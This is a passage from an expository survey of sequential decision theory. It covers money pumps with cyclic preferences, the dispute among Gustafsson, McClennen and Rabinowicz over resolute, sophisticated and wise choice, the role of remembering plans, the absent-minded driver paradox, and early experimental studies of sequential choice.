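| Counter-preferential | The agent prefers C to A but refuses C. |
| Revision | Making the plan has changed its preferences, so it now prefers A and refuses C. |
| Constraint | Making the plan has removed its ability to accept C, so it keeps A. |
| Second-order | It still prefers C to A, but a further preference for being steadfast leads it to refuse. |
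| Fine-grained | It prefers keeping A as planned to taking C against the plan, so it refuses. |
| Conservative | It keeps a plan only while it does not prefer to drop it, so it takes C. |

### Whether a past decision is a reason

On the counter-preferential account, the agent refuses C even though it prefers C to A. Gustafsson replies that an agent's preferences should cover everything it cares about. If it prefers C all things considered, that preference already accounts for any reason to choose A, so refusing C is irrational.

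The philosopher David Gauthier suggested that the agent has a reason to refuse because keeping the plan leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Without the plan, the agent would have accepted A− at node 1. With it, the agent has A, which it prefers. Michael Bratman answered that this comparison no longer matters when the time comes to act. At node 3 the agent can have only A or C, and it prefers C. Avoiding A− was a good reason to make the plan, but it is no reason to carry the plan out once A− is no longer possible.

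In his review of McClennen's book, John Broome made the more general point, as Gustafsson reports it, that merely having decided to do something gives one no reason to do it. Decisions often come with other reasons to carry them out. Parents who have decided on a holiday may have promised it to their children, or may not want to spend another evening comparing hotels. But in the Upfront Money Pump, nobody relies on the agent's plan, and reconsidering it takes no time or effort.

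If the agent takes C, even its earlier self has little reason to complain, because it already preferred C to A at node 1. The case is different for someone who resolves in the morning not to drink in the evening. He wants to stay sober when he makes the resolution, so drinking would frustrate that earlier wish.

McClennen could answer that Bratman's argument assumes separability, because A− has become irrelevant only if nothing but the remaining options matters. He would be right, but Gauthier's comparison doesn't settle the matter either. It shows that an agent does better if it is disposed to keep its plans. To conclude that refusing C is rational, one must also accept that it is rational to carry out a plan if it was rational to adopt it and nothing unexpected has happened since, which Gustafsson denies.

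### Changing the preference or losing the option

McClennen (1990) favours the revision account, on which the agent has come to prefer A to C at node 3 and so has nothing to resist. Gustafsson thinks this supports the critics of cyclic preferences, because if an agent has to stop preferring C to A to escape exploitation, its original preferences look as faulty as before. A defender could reply that the change needs to last only as long as the plan, and that the agent would still take C over A in a fresh choice.

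Gustafsson also argues that changing one's preferences would be an extra option. The agent could refuse A− at node 1 with or without changing its preferences, so the decision tree should show both moves. We can then attach a penalty to the change that is severe enough that the agent would prefer any other outcome. The agent will then not change its preferences, and the exploiter's offers work as before.

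Rabinowicz can partly answer this, because he denies that adopting a plan is a separate move when the agent still has to decide at every node. It is also hard to imagine how an exploiter could charge people for making up their minds. But Gustafsson needs only a possible situation in which the preferences lead to a loss, and an exploiter who could detect and fine people's resolutions seems possible.

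Sobel raised a different worry, which Rabinowicz reports. McClennen assumes that settling on an option makes it look better. Sobel suggests that the opposite may happen to an agent with cyclic preferences. As the agent becomes sure that it will choose A, the option it prefers to A may look more attractive, and the same may happen with every other option in the cycle. Such an agent might be unable to rationally settle on any option.

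On the constraint account, the agent keeps A because it can no longer do anything else. Gustafsson objects that people who have made a plan can still break it. An agent that had lost this ability would be like Odysseus tied to the mast, and the Upfront Money Pump does not include an option of tying oneself up. If that option is added, one can again attach a cost that makes it unattractive. The account is more plausible if the agent could break its plan but will not. Rabinowicz bases his theory of wise choice on predictions about whether the agent will keep its plan.

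### "I could have had A"

An agent might still prefer C to A but keep to the plan because of a second-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson objects that if the agent cares about being steadfast, this belongs in its ordinary preferences, so no second layer is needed. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) raises a psychological problem with similar accounts. Temptation makes a person's reasons for giving in so vivid that a second-order desire to hold out is unlikely to prevail, even if there are extra reasons for it. This problem is less serious at node 3, where the agent may prefer C calmly.

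In 1997 McClennen thought the right theory would combine changed preferences, lost options and second-order preferences. He admitted, in a passage Rabinowicz quotes, that he had not yet worked out a version that fully satisfied him.

The fine-grained account avoids the second layer by counting whether the agent follows its plan as part of the outcome. At node 3 the agent chooses between "A, as planned" and "C, against the plan". It may prefer "A, as planned" even though it would prefer C to A if it had no plan.

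Following a plan exactly seems to require a preference about how one reaches an outcome, as well as about the outcome itself. Suppose an agent facing the persistent exploiter plans to accept the first two offers and refuse the third, so that it ends with B. After accepting the first offer, it could refuse the second, then accept it when the exploiter repeats it. It would still end with B, having paid the same amount. Rabinowicz points out that to rule out this detour, the agent must also care how it gets B.

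Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about a plan for its own sake, for Broome's reason. He then considers an agent that cares about not being money-pumped. At node 3 of the Standard Money Pump, the agent holds B and can pay a little to get A back, which would leave it with A−. It might refuse because it could have kept A for free, but Gustafsson regards that lost opportunity as a sunk cost. Refusing would not recover the opportunity, and the agent still prefers A− to B. Similarly, a traveller who has missed a free bus gains nothing by refusing a cheap taxi on the grounds that the bus was free.

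This does not make it rational to be money-pumped. Gustafsson holds that it is irrational to pay for something one could keep for free, but not necessarily irrational to pay for something one can no longer have for free. He notes that Robert Nozick rejected the rule that people should ignore sunk costs, and cites Steele's rebuttal of Nozick.

The Upfront Money Pump is harder for him, because the exploiter asks for payment at node 1, before the agent has lost anything. An agent that wants to avoid being money-pumped can refuse A− without considering the past. After that, nobody can money-pump it, so it follows its ordinary preferences, takes B at node 2, and pays nothing.

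Gustafsson replies that the agent can predict at node 1 that it will not keep A, so it should treat A as a cost that will be sunk and choose between A− and B. This seems less convincing than what he says about the Standard Money Pump. At node 3 of that pump, A is gone whatever the agent does. At node 1 of the Upfront Money Pump, the only reason the agent can't count on keeping A is what it would itself do later. Gustafsson also criticises cyclic preferences because they make an agent pay for something it could have kept. He thinks this fact matters when we judge the agent, but he does not allow the agent to care about it for its own sake.

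Gustafsson has a good reason to limit what can count as part of an outcome. Without a limit, people could excuse any series of choices by describing the results finely enough, and no preferences would be irrational. His rule is to treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. The mother in Machina's example may count a fair toss as part of the outcome, because a rational person can care about fairness. But if no rational person cares whether they keep A as planned or just keep A, these are the same outcome.

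The rule does not determine which concerns are rational, and Gustafsson acknowledges that he departs from purely formal decision theory here. Someone who thinks a reasonable person can value being true to her own decisions can accept his rule and still distinguish the outcomes.

### Plans as tie-breakers

The conservative account helps agents who cannot rank some of their options, but not the agent at node 3, who prefers C and takes it. Kay, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cannot rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month painting course. She considers neither better, but she doesn't consider them equally good either, because adding a seventh day to the holiday would not make it better than the course.

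Suppose Kay turns down the seven-day holiday because she plans to take the course. She then learns that she can still have six days at the beach, and she switches. Neither choice goes against her preferences, but she ends up with six days when she could have had seven. If she had been willing to drop her plan only for something she preferred, she would have taken the course.

Gustafsson discusses a decision tree with this structure and sees nothing irrational in switching. Kay had a reason not to plan on six days when seven were available, but seven are no longer available. Her switch may make her earlier refusal look foolish, but that does not make the switch irrational. Rabinowicz, who proposed the conservative policy in 1995, may not disagree. Gustafsson says Rabinowicz stressed that an agent may rationally *expect* to keep its plans in such cases.

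### Wise choice

Rabinowicz's 1995 theory of wise choice gives such expectations a larger role. In Rabinowicz's summary, the agent considers each possible plan and rules out those it would not carry out if it adopted them. It then picks an outcome worth choosing from those the remaining plans lead to, and adopts a plan that leads to that outcome.

A sophisticated agent also predicts its later choices, but it assumes that its plans will not influence them. A wise agent takes account of how far it tends to follow its plans, so its choices in the Upfront Money Pump depend on its self-control. The table uses the uncovered-choice rule to pick from the remaining outcomes.

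| Self-control | Outcomes the agent would reach if it planned to | Outcomes worth choosing among these |
|---|---|---|
| It always follows its preference at the time | A−, B | A− |
| It can hold out at node 2 but not at node 3 | A−, B, C | A−, B, C |
| It can hold out at every node | A, A−, B, C | A, B, C |

A wise agent without self-control behaves like a sophisticated one and pays for A, while one with full self-control behaves like a resolute one. An agent with partial self-control would refuse B to get C but would not refuse C to keep A. Its self-control gives it more plans to choose from, but once A is no longer available, the rule permits A−, so the agent may still pay.

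Wise choice is a rule for what the agent should plan at node 1, and it leaves open whether the agent is rational to refuse C at node 3. Rabinowicz even allows that a wise agent may expect its later choices to be unwise. Gustafsson could therefore agree that an agent with strong self-control should plan to keep A, and still consider the agent irrational when it keeps A.

Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, concludes that wise choice can be treated as sophisticated choice if the agent's situation is described differently. This would remove the need for a separate theory of wise choice, but he finds that the approach has drawbacks and limits.

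### Judging a moment or a life

Rabinowicz thinks that whether a decision is rational depends on the agent's beliefs and values at the time, so rationality does not require self-control. People who cannot control what they will do next week should take this into account, but their lack of control does not make today's decision irrational. Self-control is a desirable ability that people have to different degrees, perhaps partly for genetic reasons, and can improve by training.

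Rabinowicz expects more of people at a single moment than over time. If someone accepted several bets at once that together guaranteed a loss, something would be deeply wrong with her, but anyone with a little logical sense would see the problem and refuse. He concludes that exploitation at a single moment would prove irrationality but is not a serious possibility. He does think people could seriously be exploited over time, but that this would not prove them irrational.

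Brian Hedden's comparison with the prisoner's dilemma supports a similar view, since a bad joint result need not show that either player chose irrationally.

Gustafsson answered that an agent's earlier and later selves have the same preferences and so should be able to coordinate. But shared preferences help people coordinate only if they provide a common aim. Two people who both prefer A to B, B to C and C to A agree about every pair but may still not know what to aim for together. Gustafsson can accept this, since he blames the cyclic preferences for the failure to coordinate.

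Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree about how to infer a fault in the agent from a bad series of choices. Gustafsson uses what he calls Rational Decomposition, the principle that if a series of choices violates a requirement of rationality, then either one of the choices was irrational or the agent's preferences or beliefs were. Accepting A− at node 1 seems rational given the agent's preferences, so he blames the preferences. Rabinowicz can reject the argument's starting assumption, because he does not think a series of choices violates a requirement of rationality merely by ending in a certain loss.

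Both of them assess decisions one at a time, whereas McClennen assesses the whole series, so he has to say whose view of the series counts. The person who fears being brainwashed overnight disagrees with her later self about the bet on H and selling it back. Rabinowicz suggests that McClennen might favour a compromise in which she takes only the bet on E, which she likes at both times.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges choices by a person's lasting concerns. Its example is someone who wants a decent retirement and always plans to save, but prefers one more small luxury whenever it is time to save. By doing what she prefers each time, she may end up with a life very different from the one she wanted. Her concern for her retirement lasts throughout, so she has a reason to save that does not depend on having planned to. But the lasting preferences of the agent at node 3 include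 the preference for C over A, so they do not by themselves show that it should refuse C.

### Thoma's defence of acting against preference

So far the agent at node 3 has known what each choice would bring. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, Thoma argues that risk makes a difference. Instrumental rationality means taking good means to one's ends, so we can judge an agent only once we know which of its attitudes set its ends.

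Thoma's agent, Frieda, faces a version of the two-stage Allais problem. If the draw goes well, she can choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Like the sophisticated agent who pays the clerk, she pays a small fee beforehand to bind herself to gambling. Whatever happens, she ends up with less money than if she had gambled without paying.

Suppose first that Frieda values gambles as ends in themselves. If her ends after the draw concern only the gambles still open to her, she is right to take the million, and she can't be criticized because she would have chosen otherwise in advance. If her ends instead concern the gambles open at the start, she should keep to the original plan, and she is not required to follow her later preference. Hammond's argument requires her both to choose as she would have in advance and to follow her preference at each node. Thoma argues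 that neither version of her ends supports both demands.

Treating gambles as ends raises a further difficulty. An agent might love certainty so much that it prefers a small sure prize to a gamble that pays more whatever happens. Thoma points out that if this love of certainty is one of the agent's ends, one cannot accuse the agent of serving its ends badly.

If only outcomes are ends and gambles are means, Frieda's payment is clearly a mistake. But her preferences between gambles then also matter less to what she should rationally choose. In Thoma's example, the Cookie Monster cares only about how many cookies it eats, and it can give up 40 cookies for a coin toss that might win it 100. Neither keeping the 40 cookies nor taking the toss obviously serves its love of cookies better, so rationality seems to permit both. Giving up 99 cookies for the same toss would normally be too extreme to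 be rational.

If both choices are permissible, an agent can choose the one it prefers less without serving its ends badly. Frieda can therefore keep her fee and gamble after the draw, although she would rather take the million. She avoids the sure loss without adopting preferences that satisfy independence. Teddy Seidenfeld had defended agents like her by saying that this plan is not really available to them, since they would take the million. Thoma replies that it is unavailable only because they insist on following their preference at the time, and that this insistence itself needs defending.

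Gustafsson would reject this argument, because he thinks an agent should not choose against its preferences between gambles either. Even if Thoma is right, her argument does not help the agent at node 3 of the Upfront Money Pump, where A and C are certain outcomes. Thoma accepts that choosing against one's preference between outcomes seems irrational in itself when there is no uncertainty. The argument therefore defends people who violate independence, but an agent with cyclic preferences over certain outcomes needs another defence.

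### When chances matter in themselves

Bradley and Stefánsson hold that chances can be valuable in themselves, and they use this view to distinguish plans worth keeping from plans worth dropping. Suppose an official can give some good to Ruth or toss a coin between Ben and Gita. If she tosses the coin, the winner gets slightly less than Ruth would have. She thinks giving two people a chance is worth this small loss. Once Ben has won, however, she could do more good by giving the whole amount to Ruth. If a sophisticated official expected to do that, she would never toss the coin.

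Bradley and Stefánsson find this too pessimistic, since people often use coin tosses to treat others fairly. They argue that Ben and Gita benefit from having a chance, however the coin lands, and that the official would destroy this benefit if she ignored the result. She therefore has a reason to keep to her plan and can predict that she will, which makes her a wise chooser in Rabinowicz's sense. The same idea explains why she should not toss again after Ben wins, since his overall chance would then be only 1/4 and Gita's would be 3/4.

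The official's past choice still matters because she can undo what it did for Ben and Gita. Other plans lack this feature. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in unknown proportions. Someone who likes to know her chances prefers a bet on "black or green", which has a 2/3 chance of winning, to one on "red or green", whose chance is between 1/3 and 1.

She then learns that the ball is not green, and she may choose between black and red. The chance of black is now between 0 and 2/3, and the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1. She no longer knows her chance of winning either bet, so she has lost her reason for favouring black. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, sticking with black would mean refusing to take account of what she has learned.

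They reach a similar verdict on the two-stage Allais problem. Someone who dislikes risk or regret can still avoid both by taking the cash after she wins the draw. She should plan to do so from the start, even though she would choose the gamble if she had to decide everything at once. This means giving up the requirement that she choose the same plan whether she decides step by step or all at once. It also seems to mean that she should not pay to have the cash option removed, because she now wants to use it.

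Thoma worries about treating chances as valuable in themselves. If chances are valuable in this way, instrumental rationality alone cannot require an agent to value a larger chance of a prize above a smaller one. Choosing an option that turns out worse in every case may then not be instrumentally irrational.

### What each side would have to concede

If Gustafsson is right about node 3, McClennen must accept that a resolute agent with cyclic preferences is irrational when it refuses C, even though it keeps money that a sophisticated agent with the same preferences would lose. He could still recommend resolve as a useful trait, but no longer as part of being rational. The case of the official with the coin would be unaffected, because Gustafsson agrees that a rational person can care about fairness.

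If McClennen is right, Gustafsson cannot rely on separability, and his backward-induction arguments no longer show that a rational agent with a benign cycle would pay. He would also have to accept that two agents with the same options and the same original preferences may rationally make different choices, just because one of them made a plan. Vicious cycles would still be a problem, since an agent that considers no outcome worth choosing cannot form a plan.

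If Rabinowicz is right, Gustafsson would have to object to cyclic preferences on grounds other than exploitation, and McClennen would have to treat resolve as optional. If Gustafsson or McClennen is right, Rabinowicz must accept that a person can make every choice well by her own standards and still be irrational, either in her preferences or over the whole series of choices.

Thoma does not settle whether gambles can be ends, but argues that either way the threat of a sure loss does not show that everyone must satisfy independence. If that is right, defenders of expected utility theory need a different argument for independence. But if only outcomes are ends, people who violate independence would have to accept that rationality does not always require them to follow their preferences between gambles, and that they must sometimes choose against those preferences to avoid a sure loss.

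## What each policy has to remember

The dispute over whether an agent should keep a plan it would rather drop is about agents that remember their plans. A resolute agent that has forgotten its plan cannot keep it. Forgetting matters less to myopic and sophisticated agents, because each policy uses different information.

An agent partway through a series of offers might have a record of five things. Suppose it planned to stop at B in the Standard Money Pump, where the exploiter offers C for A, then B for C, then A− for B. It has now reached node 3.

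| What the agent might store | What this is at node 3 |
|---|---|
| What it now holds | B |
| Which offers remain | A− in exchange for B |
| The plan it adopted | accept two offers, refuse the third |
| Its past choices | it accepted twice |
| The options no longer open | A and C |

An agent may remember that it accepted two offers but not what it gave up. Options can also disappear without any choice by the agent, as when the result of a random draw rules out the prizes that depended on the other result.

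### Agents that only look ahead

A myopic agent compares what it holds with the current offer. At node 3 it takes A− over B, and it would do the same if it had started with B and never traded.

A sophisticated agent also needs to know which offers remain, because it predicts how it will respond to them. It doesn't need to remember its earlier choices. In the pump with the persistent exploiter, who repeats refused offers, the agent may hold C at the last offer because it accepted the first offer and refused the second, or because it refused the first and accepted the second. In both cases it is offered B for C and accepts, because it prefers B.

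A naive agent needs no more memory than a sophisticated one, since it picks its aim from the outcomes it can still reach.

An agent can satisfy Gustafsson's principle of decision-tree separability even if it remembers every trade it has made, provided the memory does not affect its choices.

This assumes that the agent's preferences stay fixed. If the candidate with the three contracts remembers paying the dean twice, she may resent him and want to refuse whatever he offers next. Her memory then affects her choice by changing her preferences.

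A sophisticated agent may also use its past choices to predict its later ones. In Gustafsson's example, an agent escapes the persistent exploiter by predicting that it would refuse the last two offers if it had accepted the first, but accept them if it had refused the first. These predictions require it to act differently in the two situations where it holds C and can swap it for B. An agent that remembered only its holding and the remaining offers could not tell these situations apart, so it could not behave as predicted. Escaping the pump this way therefore requires some record of past choices.

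### Storing a plan or working it out again

A resolute agent at node 3 has to remember that it planned to stop at B. The record can be very short. In this pump, the agent could store just the letter B, accept offers until it holds B, and then refuse. Against an exploiter with thirty offers, it needs to store only "keep A".

When chance events can lead to different nodes, the agent needs an entry for each node it may reach. With twenty such nodes and two options at each, it needs twenty entries. An agent that stored only the decision tree might have to compare over a million plans to work out its own plan again.

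To work out the same plan again, the agent needs the original tree, including the options it can no longer reach. It also needs a fixed rule for choosing among equally acceptable plans. In the Upfront Money Pump, where the exploiter offers A−, then B, then C in exchange for A, the uncovered-choice rule lets the agent aim for A, B or C. Suppose the agent's fixed rule is to keep what it started with if that is permitted. At node 3 it can apply this rule to the original tree, find that it must have planned to keep A, and refuse C. If it had picked A at random, working through the tree again might lead it to C.

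An agent that does not remember its plan can sometimes infer it from its past choices. At node 3 of the Standard Money Pump, an agent that knows the original tree and remembers accepting twice can conclude that it was aiming for B, since it would not have aimed for A−. But at node 3 of the Upfront Money Pump, it remembers refusing A− and B, which fits both a plan to keep A and a plan to get C.

An agent can avoid paying without recovering its plan. Suppose that at node 3 of the Standard Money Pump it remembers that A, B and C were acceptable at the start and A− was not. If it chooses only outcomes that were acceptable then, it has to keep B. Gustafsson would object that the agent is letting a sunk cost affect its choice.

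Machina's agent has to remember the risks it has borne, but not its plan. In the two-stage Allais problem, it could forget its plan and still gamble, but if it forgot the risk, it would take the $2,400. McClennen's agent could forget the risk and still gamble, as long as it remembered that it had planned to.

What a resolute agent must remember also depends on why it sticks to its plan. If making the plan changed its preferences, so that it now prefers A to C, it could forget the plan and still refuse C. If it refuses C because it values "A, as planned", it has to know what it planned.

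An agent whose beliefs have changed needs a record of the old beliefs too. The person who fears being brainwashed thinks today that the best plan is to take the bookmaker's bets and refuse to sell tomorrow. If she reworked the same decision tree tomorrow with her new probabilities, she would conclude that she should sell.

The tree she uses must also be the one she had in mind when she planned. Hill (2013) similarly argues in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* that, to judge whether people keep their plans, one should compare their later choices with their plans for the situations they actually envisaged. In his example, an investor is waiting for news about a company's new drug. An analyst may assume that the company will report whether the drug performed badly, but the investor may think that it could also report nothing, which gives her three situations to plan for. An agent that tried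 to work out its old plan from the analyst's tree could arrive at a plan it never made.

A plan is sometimes easier to remember than the reasons for it. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), the economists Piccione and Rubinstein give the example of a battlefield officer who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can tell it whether to fire. They suggest that, similarly, someone may be unable to memorise a detailed report but can remember what he decided to do after reading it.

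### A resolute agent that forgets

Suppose a resolute agent enters the Standard Money Pump planning to stop at B. It swaps A for C and C for B, and then forgets its plan. It still knows that it holds B and can swap it for A−.

The agent has no plan, so it makes one from the options that remain, B and A−. It prefers A−, so it plans to take A− and does so. It has now paid for A, which it could have kept without paying.

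The agent's willpower never failed, since it carried out every plan it could remember. But it made the same trades as a naive agent that planned to stop at B and then changed its mind, so an observer who saw only the trades could not tell them apart.

The result changes if the agent expects to forget, because it then knows that it will not carry out the plan to stop at B. An agent that follows Rabinowicz's theory of wise choice would therefore rule that plan out. If it expects to forget every plan, it chooses as a sophisticated agent does. This saves it money in the Standard Money Pump, where it stops at C, but costs it money in the Upfront Money Pump, where it accepts A−. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent would do better if it wrongly trusted its memory, because it would refuse A−, intending to keep A, then forget its plan and end up with B or C without paying.

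An agent that expects to forget its plan could write it down, but the note would not bind the agent, which could read it and ignore it. A sophisticated agent would ignore the note at node 3, because it does not count a past plan as a reason to act.

### The policies against three pumps

The table shows what each kind of agent can end up with if it starts from A, follows the uncovered-choice rule and prefers C to A−. The persistent exploiter makes three offers and charges only for the last trade back to A. The agent in the bottom row loses its plan after each choice without expecting to lose it.

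| Agent | Standard pump | Persistent exploiter | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | A− | A− | C |
| Naive | A, C or A− | B, C or A− | B or C |
| Sophisticated | C | A− | A− |
| Resolute, remembers its plan | A, B or C | A, B or C | A, B or C |
| Resolute, forgets its plan | A, C or A− | B, C or A− | B or C |

Only the resolute agent that remembers its plan is safe in all three pumps. Its choice of plan affects what it ends up with, but it never pays, provided a rule excludes A− at the start.

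The Upfront Money Pump exploits the sophisticated agent but not the myopic one, which considers only the present offer. A better memory would not help the sophisticated agent, because it already has all the information its policy uses.

Whether the naive and forgetful agents pay can depend on which permitted outcome they aim for. In the Standard Money Pump, they avoid paying only if they aim for A at node 1 or for C at node 2. If they pick at random among the permitted outcomes each time, they keep A with probability 1/3, stop at C with probability 2/9, and pay with probability 4/9. An agent that forgets only once, just before node 3, pays only if it planned to stop at B, which happens with probability 1/3.

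Against the persistent exploiter, the naive agent and the forgetful agent pay if they accept the first two offers. If they refuse at least one of them, they end up with B or C. They cannot end up with A, because they would swap it for C at the last offer. In the Upfront Money Pump, they never pay, because the rule excludes A− as long as they can still get A.

### The absent-minded driver

The forgetful agent in these pumps doesn't remember its plan but still knows where it is in the tree. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the best-known example of the opposite case, an agent that remembers its plan but not where it is.

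An agent's experience at a node is the sequence of situations it has faced and actions it has taken to get there. The agent has perfect recall if its experience is the same at every pair of nodes it cannot tell apart, and imperfect recall otherwise. It is absent-minded if it passes through one node on the way to another and cannot tell the two apart.

In an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, a man in a bar is planning his drive home. The second highway exit takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and missing both leads to a motel, worth 1. The two intersections look the same, and when he reaches one, he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. Piccione and Rubinstein assume he cannot use any external reminder. If he could tie a knot in his handkerchief at the first intersection, he would get home every time.

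Suppose first that he cannot randomise. He gets 0 if he always exits and 1 if he never does, so he plans not to exit. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2, so he wants to change his plan. Yet he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection, and his preferences have not changed. His new reasoning also undermines itself, because a driver who always exits must be at the first intersection, where he should drive on.

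Now let him continue with probability p at each intersection. As seen from the bar, he gets 4 with probability p(1 − p) and 1 with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest, at 4/3, when p = 2/3, so the best plan is to exit with probability 1/3 at each intersection. Tossing a fair coin is worth 1.25, and always continuing 1. Randomising helps only because the driver is absent-minded. Piccione and Rubinstein repeat a 1957 proof by Isbell that an expected-utility maximiser who is not absent-minded always has a non-random plan at least as good as any random one.

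The conflict returns on the road. If the driver follows this plan, he always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two-thirds of the time. Over many trips, three-fifths of the intersections he reaches are first ones, so he gives the first intersection a probability of 3/5. Suppose that whatever he decides now will also apply at the next intersection. From the first intersection, continuing with probability p is worth 4p − 3p². From the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. Its expected value is therefore

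(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p).

Keeping to p = 2/3 is worth 1.6, but switching to p = 1/3 is worth 1.8, so he wants to exit more often. Following p = 1/3 from the start would have been worth only 1. The change resembles a trade in a money pump, since it looks good when he considers it but leaves him worse off if he always makes it.

A driver who expects to revise his plan in this way must also revise his beliefs about where he is. The more often he exits, the more likely he is to be at the first intersection, and the less reason he has to exit. His plan and beliefs are consistent only if he exits with probability 5/9. He then has no reason to change his policy at an intersection, but the policy's expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than 4/3.

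### Should the driver revise his plan?

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that planning and acting involve different considerations but deny that there is any paradox. As Piccione and Rubinstein report their view, the driver can determine only what he does at the intersection where he is, and he should treat his action at the other intersection as given, although he knows he will reason the same way there.

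With this assumption, the driver has no reason to depart from his original plan. Suppose he expects to exit with probability 1/3 at the other intersection. If he exits now, he gets 4 with probability 2/5, which is worth 8/5. If he continues, his prospects are worth (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2 if he is at the first intersection, and he gets 1 if he is at the second. Continuing is therefore also worth (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 8/5. *The Forgetful Passenger*, also by Aumann, Hart and Perry, presents the general result that the best decision when planning is also the best when acting. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) reaches a similar conclusion by a somewhat different analysis, in which the driver's evaluation of his plan changes on the road but only appears to give him a reason to abandon it.

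In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, the economist Itzhak Gilboa (1997) blames the problem's setup, arguing that no decision problem should be described so that an agent passes through two nodes it cannot tell apart. Piccione and Rubinstein explain that he replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may have to act first, and neither of whom controls the other. If both follow the same policy, the only one from which neither would depart is to exit with probability 1/3. But it is also stable for one agent always to exit and the other always to continue. This arrangement is worth 2 on average, more than the driver can average under any policy. Piccione and Rubinstein take this as a sign that Gilboa has changed the problem.

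They also object to treating the driver's behavior at the other intersection as given. He will face the same circumstances at the next intersection, so changing his mind here may be evidence of what he will do there. They imagine that he runs a computer program at each intersection. The program tells him what to do, then lets him type Y to follow its answer or N to replace it with a program that continues with some other probability from then on. Suppose the program recommends continuing with probability 2/3 and N would change this to 1/3. If he assumes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection and would do so again, typing N is worth 1.8 and typing Y is worth 1.6.

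In this version the driver can clearly change what he will do later, which Aumann and colleagues assume he cannot do. An ordinary driver at the wheel may be able to decide only about the exit he is at. Piccione and Rubinstein think the usual description of the problem does not settle what the driver can control, and they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. But they say that committing to the plan that is best at the outset is obviously the right rule of behaviour.

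Even if Aumann and colleagues are right, the driver still has to remember his plan or work it out again from the decision tree. Exiting and continuing are equally good at the intersection, so he has no reason there to prefer exiting with the planned probability of 1/3 over exiting with probability 1/2. Only one plan is best, so he does not need a rule for choosing among several, as the agent with cyclic preferences does.

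The dispute also depends on what the driver should believe about where he is. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, connects this question with the problem of Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters wake her once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they erase her memory of the first waking. "Thirders" think that when she wakes she should give heads a probability of 1/3, and "halfers" think 1/2. Schwarz argues that the driver's paradox arises only for thirders.

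Piccione and Rubinstein found that the conflict remained under a rule close to the halfer view, which gives each complete route its original probability and divides it equally among the intersections on that route. Under the plan that looked best at the bar, the driver assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first intersection. If his decision covers both intersections, he would rather continue with probability 5/12 than 2/3.

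They also show that this rule can expose an agent to "a sort of money pump". Suppose a coin toss decides whether a traveller takes a route with one intersection or a route with two, and he cannot tell the three intersections apart. At each one, somebody offers him a deal that pays $1.10 if he is on the short route and costs him $1 if he is on the long one. Under the rule, he gives each route a probability of 1/2, so he expects to gain 5 cents from the deal and accepts. But on the long route he accepts twice and loses $2, so on average he loses 45 cents. If he gave each intersection a probability of 1/3, he would refuse.

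This is weaker than the earlier pumps, because the traveller gains money if the coin puts him on the short route. But his preferences are ordinary, and remembering whether he had already accepted a deal would be enough to protect him on the long route.

### Writing the past into the present

A defender of separability can reply that a remembered plan exists in the present. If the agent has a note that reads "stop at B", the note exists now. Anything that affects a choice must be present in some form when the agent makes it, so one can always describe the agent as responding to its present state.

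Two resolute agents that both hold C can respond differently to the persistent exploiter's last offer, which is to swap C for B. One accepts because it planned to end with B, and the other refuses because it planned to end with C. Their choices therefore depend on more than what they hold and what is on offer. If their plans count as part of their present state, they are in different states, and each choice depends only on the agent's present state.

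But this redescription alone does not make the second agent's choice compatible with separability. The two agents can still reach the same outcomes, B and C, and both prefer B to C. If what is rational depends only on what lies ahead, one agent's note cannot make it rational to refuse B if refusing would otherwise be irrational.

To change that, the outcomes have to include the plan. The second agent then chooses between "C, as planned" and "B, against the plan", while the first chooses between different outcomes, so separability allows them to act differently. But separability then no longer rules much out. If every outcome includes its complete history, two nodes with different histories never have the same outcomes ahead, and the principle cannot require an agent to treat them alike. Gustafsson notes that some of his money pumps may then be impossible, because outcomes whose descriptions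 include the rest of a decision tree can occur only in trees that fit those descriptions.

Under justifiable choice, the past instead affects which moves the agent considers, because the agent crosses out moves that belong only to dominated plans. Jaffray points out that this restores separability. If the agent somehow reached node 3 of the Standard Money Pump, it would keep B without having to remember A, because it would already have crossed out the swap for A−. However, its choice satisfies separability only in the reduced tree, which leaves out the crossed-out moves. In the original tree, the exploiter is still offering the swap, and the agent crossed it out only because A was once available.

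## What experiments show about how people choose in sequence

A resolute agent that remembers its plan avoids paying in all three money pumps, but this is of little use to people who can't keep to their plans. Economists have tested whether people are resolute by giving them two choices in a row with a random draw in between. These experiments mostly concern people who violate the independence axiom, as in the two-stage Allais problem, and don't test what someone with cyclic preferences would do in the Upfront Money Pump.

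### Choices and bids

In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Lotito (2007) studied 50 students at the University of York. In one of their decision trees, a student could either take a lottery that paid £31 with a 25 percent chance and £1 otherwise, or enter a draw. The draw gave the student a 25 percent chance of choosing between £30 for certain and an 80 percent chance of £50, and otherwise paid nothing.

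Suppose a student would take the £30 in a direct choice but, before the draw, ranks the plan to gamble first, the fixed lottery second and the plan to take the £30 last. Her choices then depend on whether she is myopic, sophisticated or resolute. Hey and Lotito also used a decision tree without the fixed lottery and asked the students to bid for the right to play each tree.

| Policy | With the fixed lottery | Without the fixed lottery | Bid for the tree without the fixed lottery |
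|---|---|---|---|
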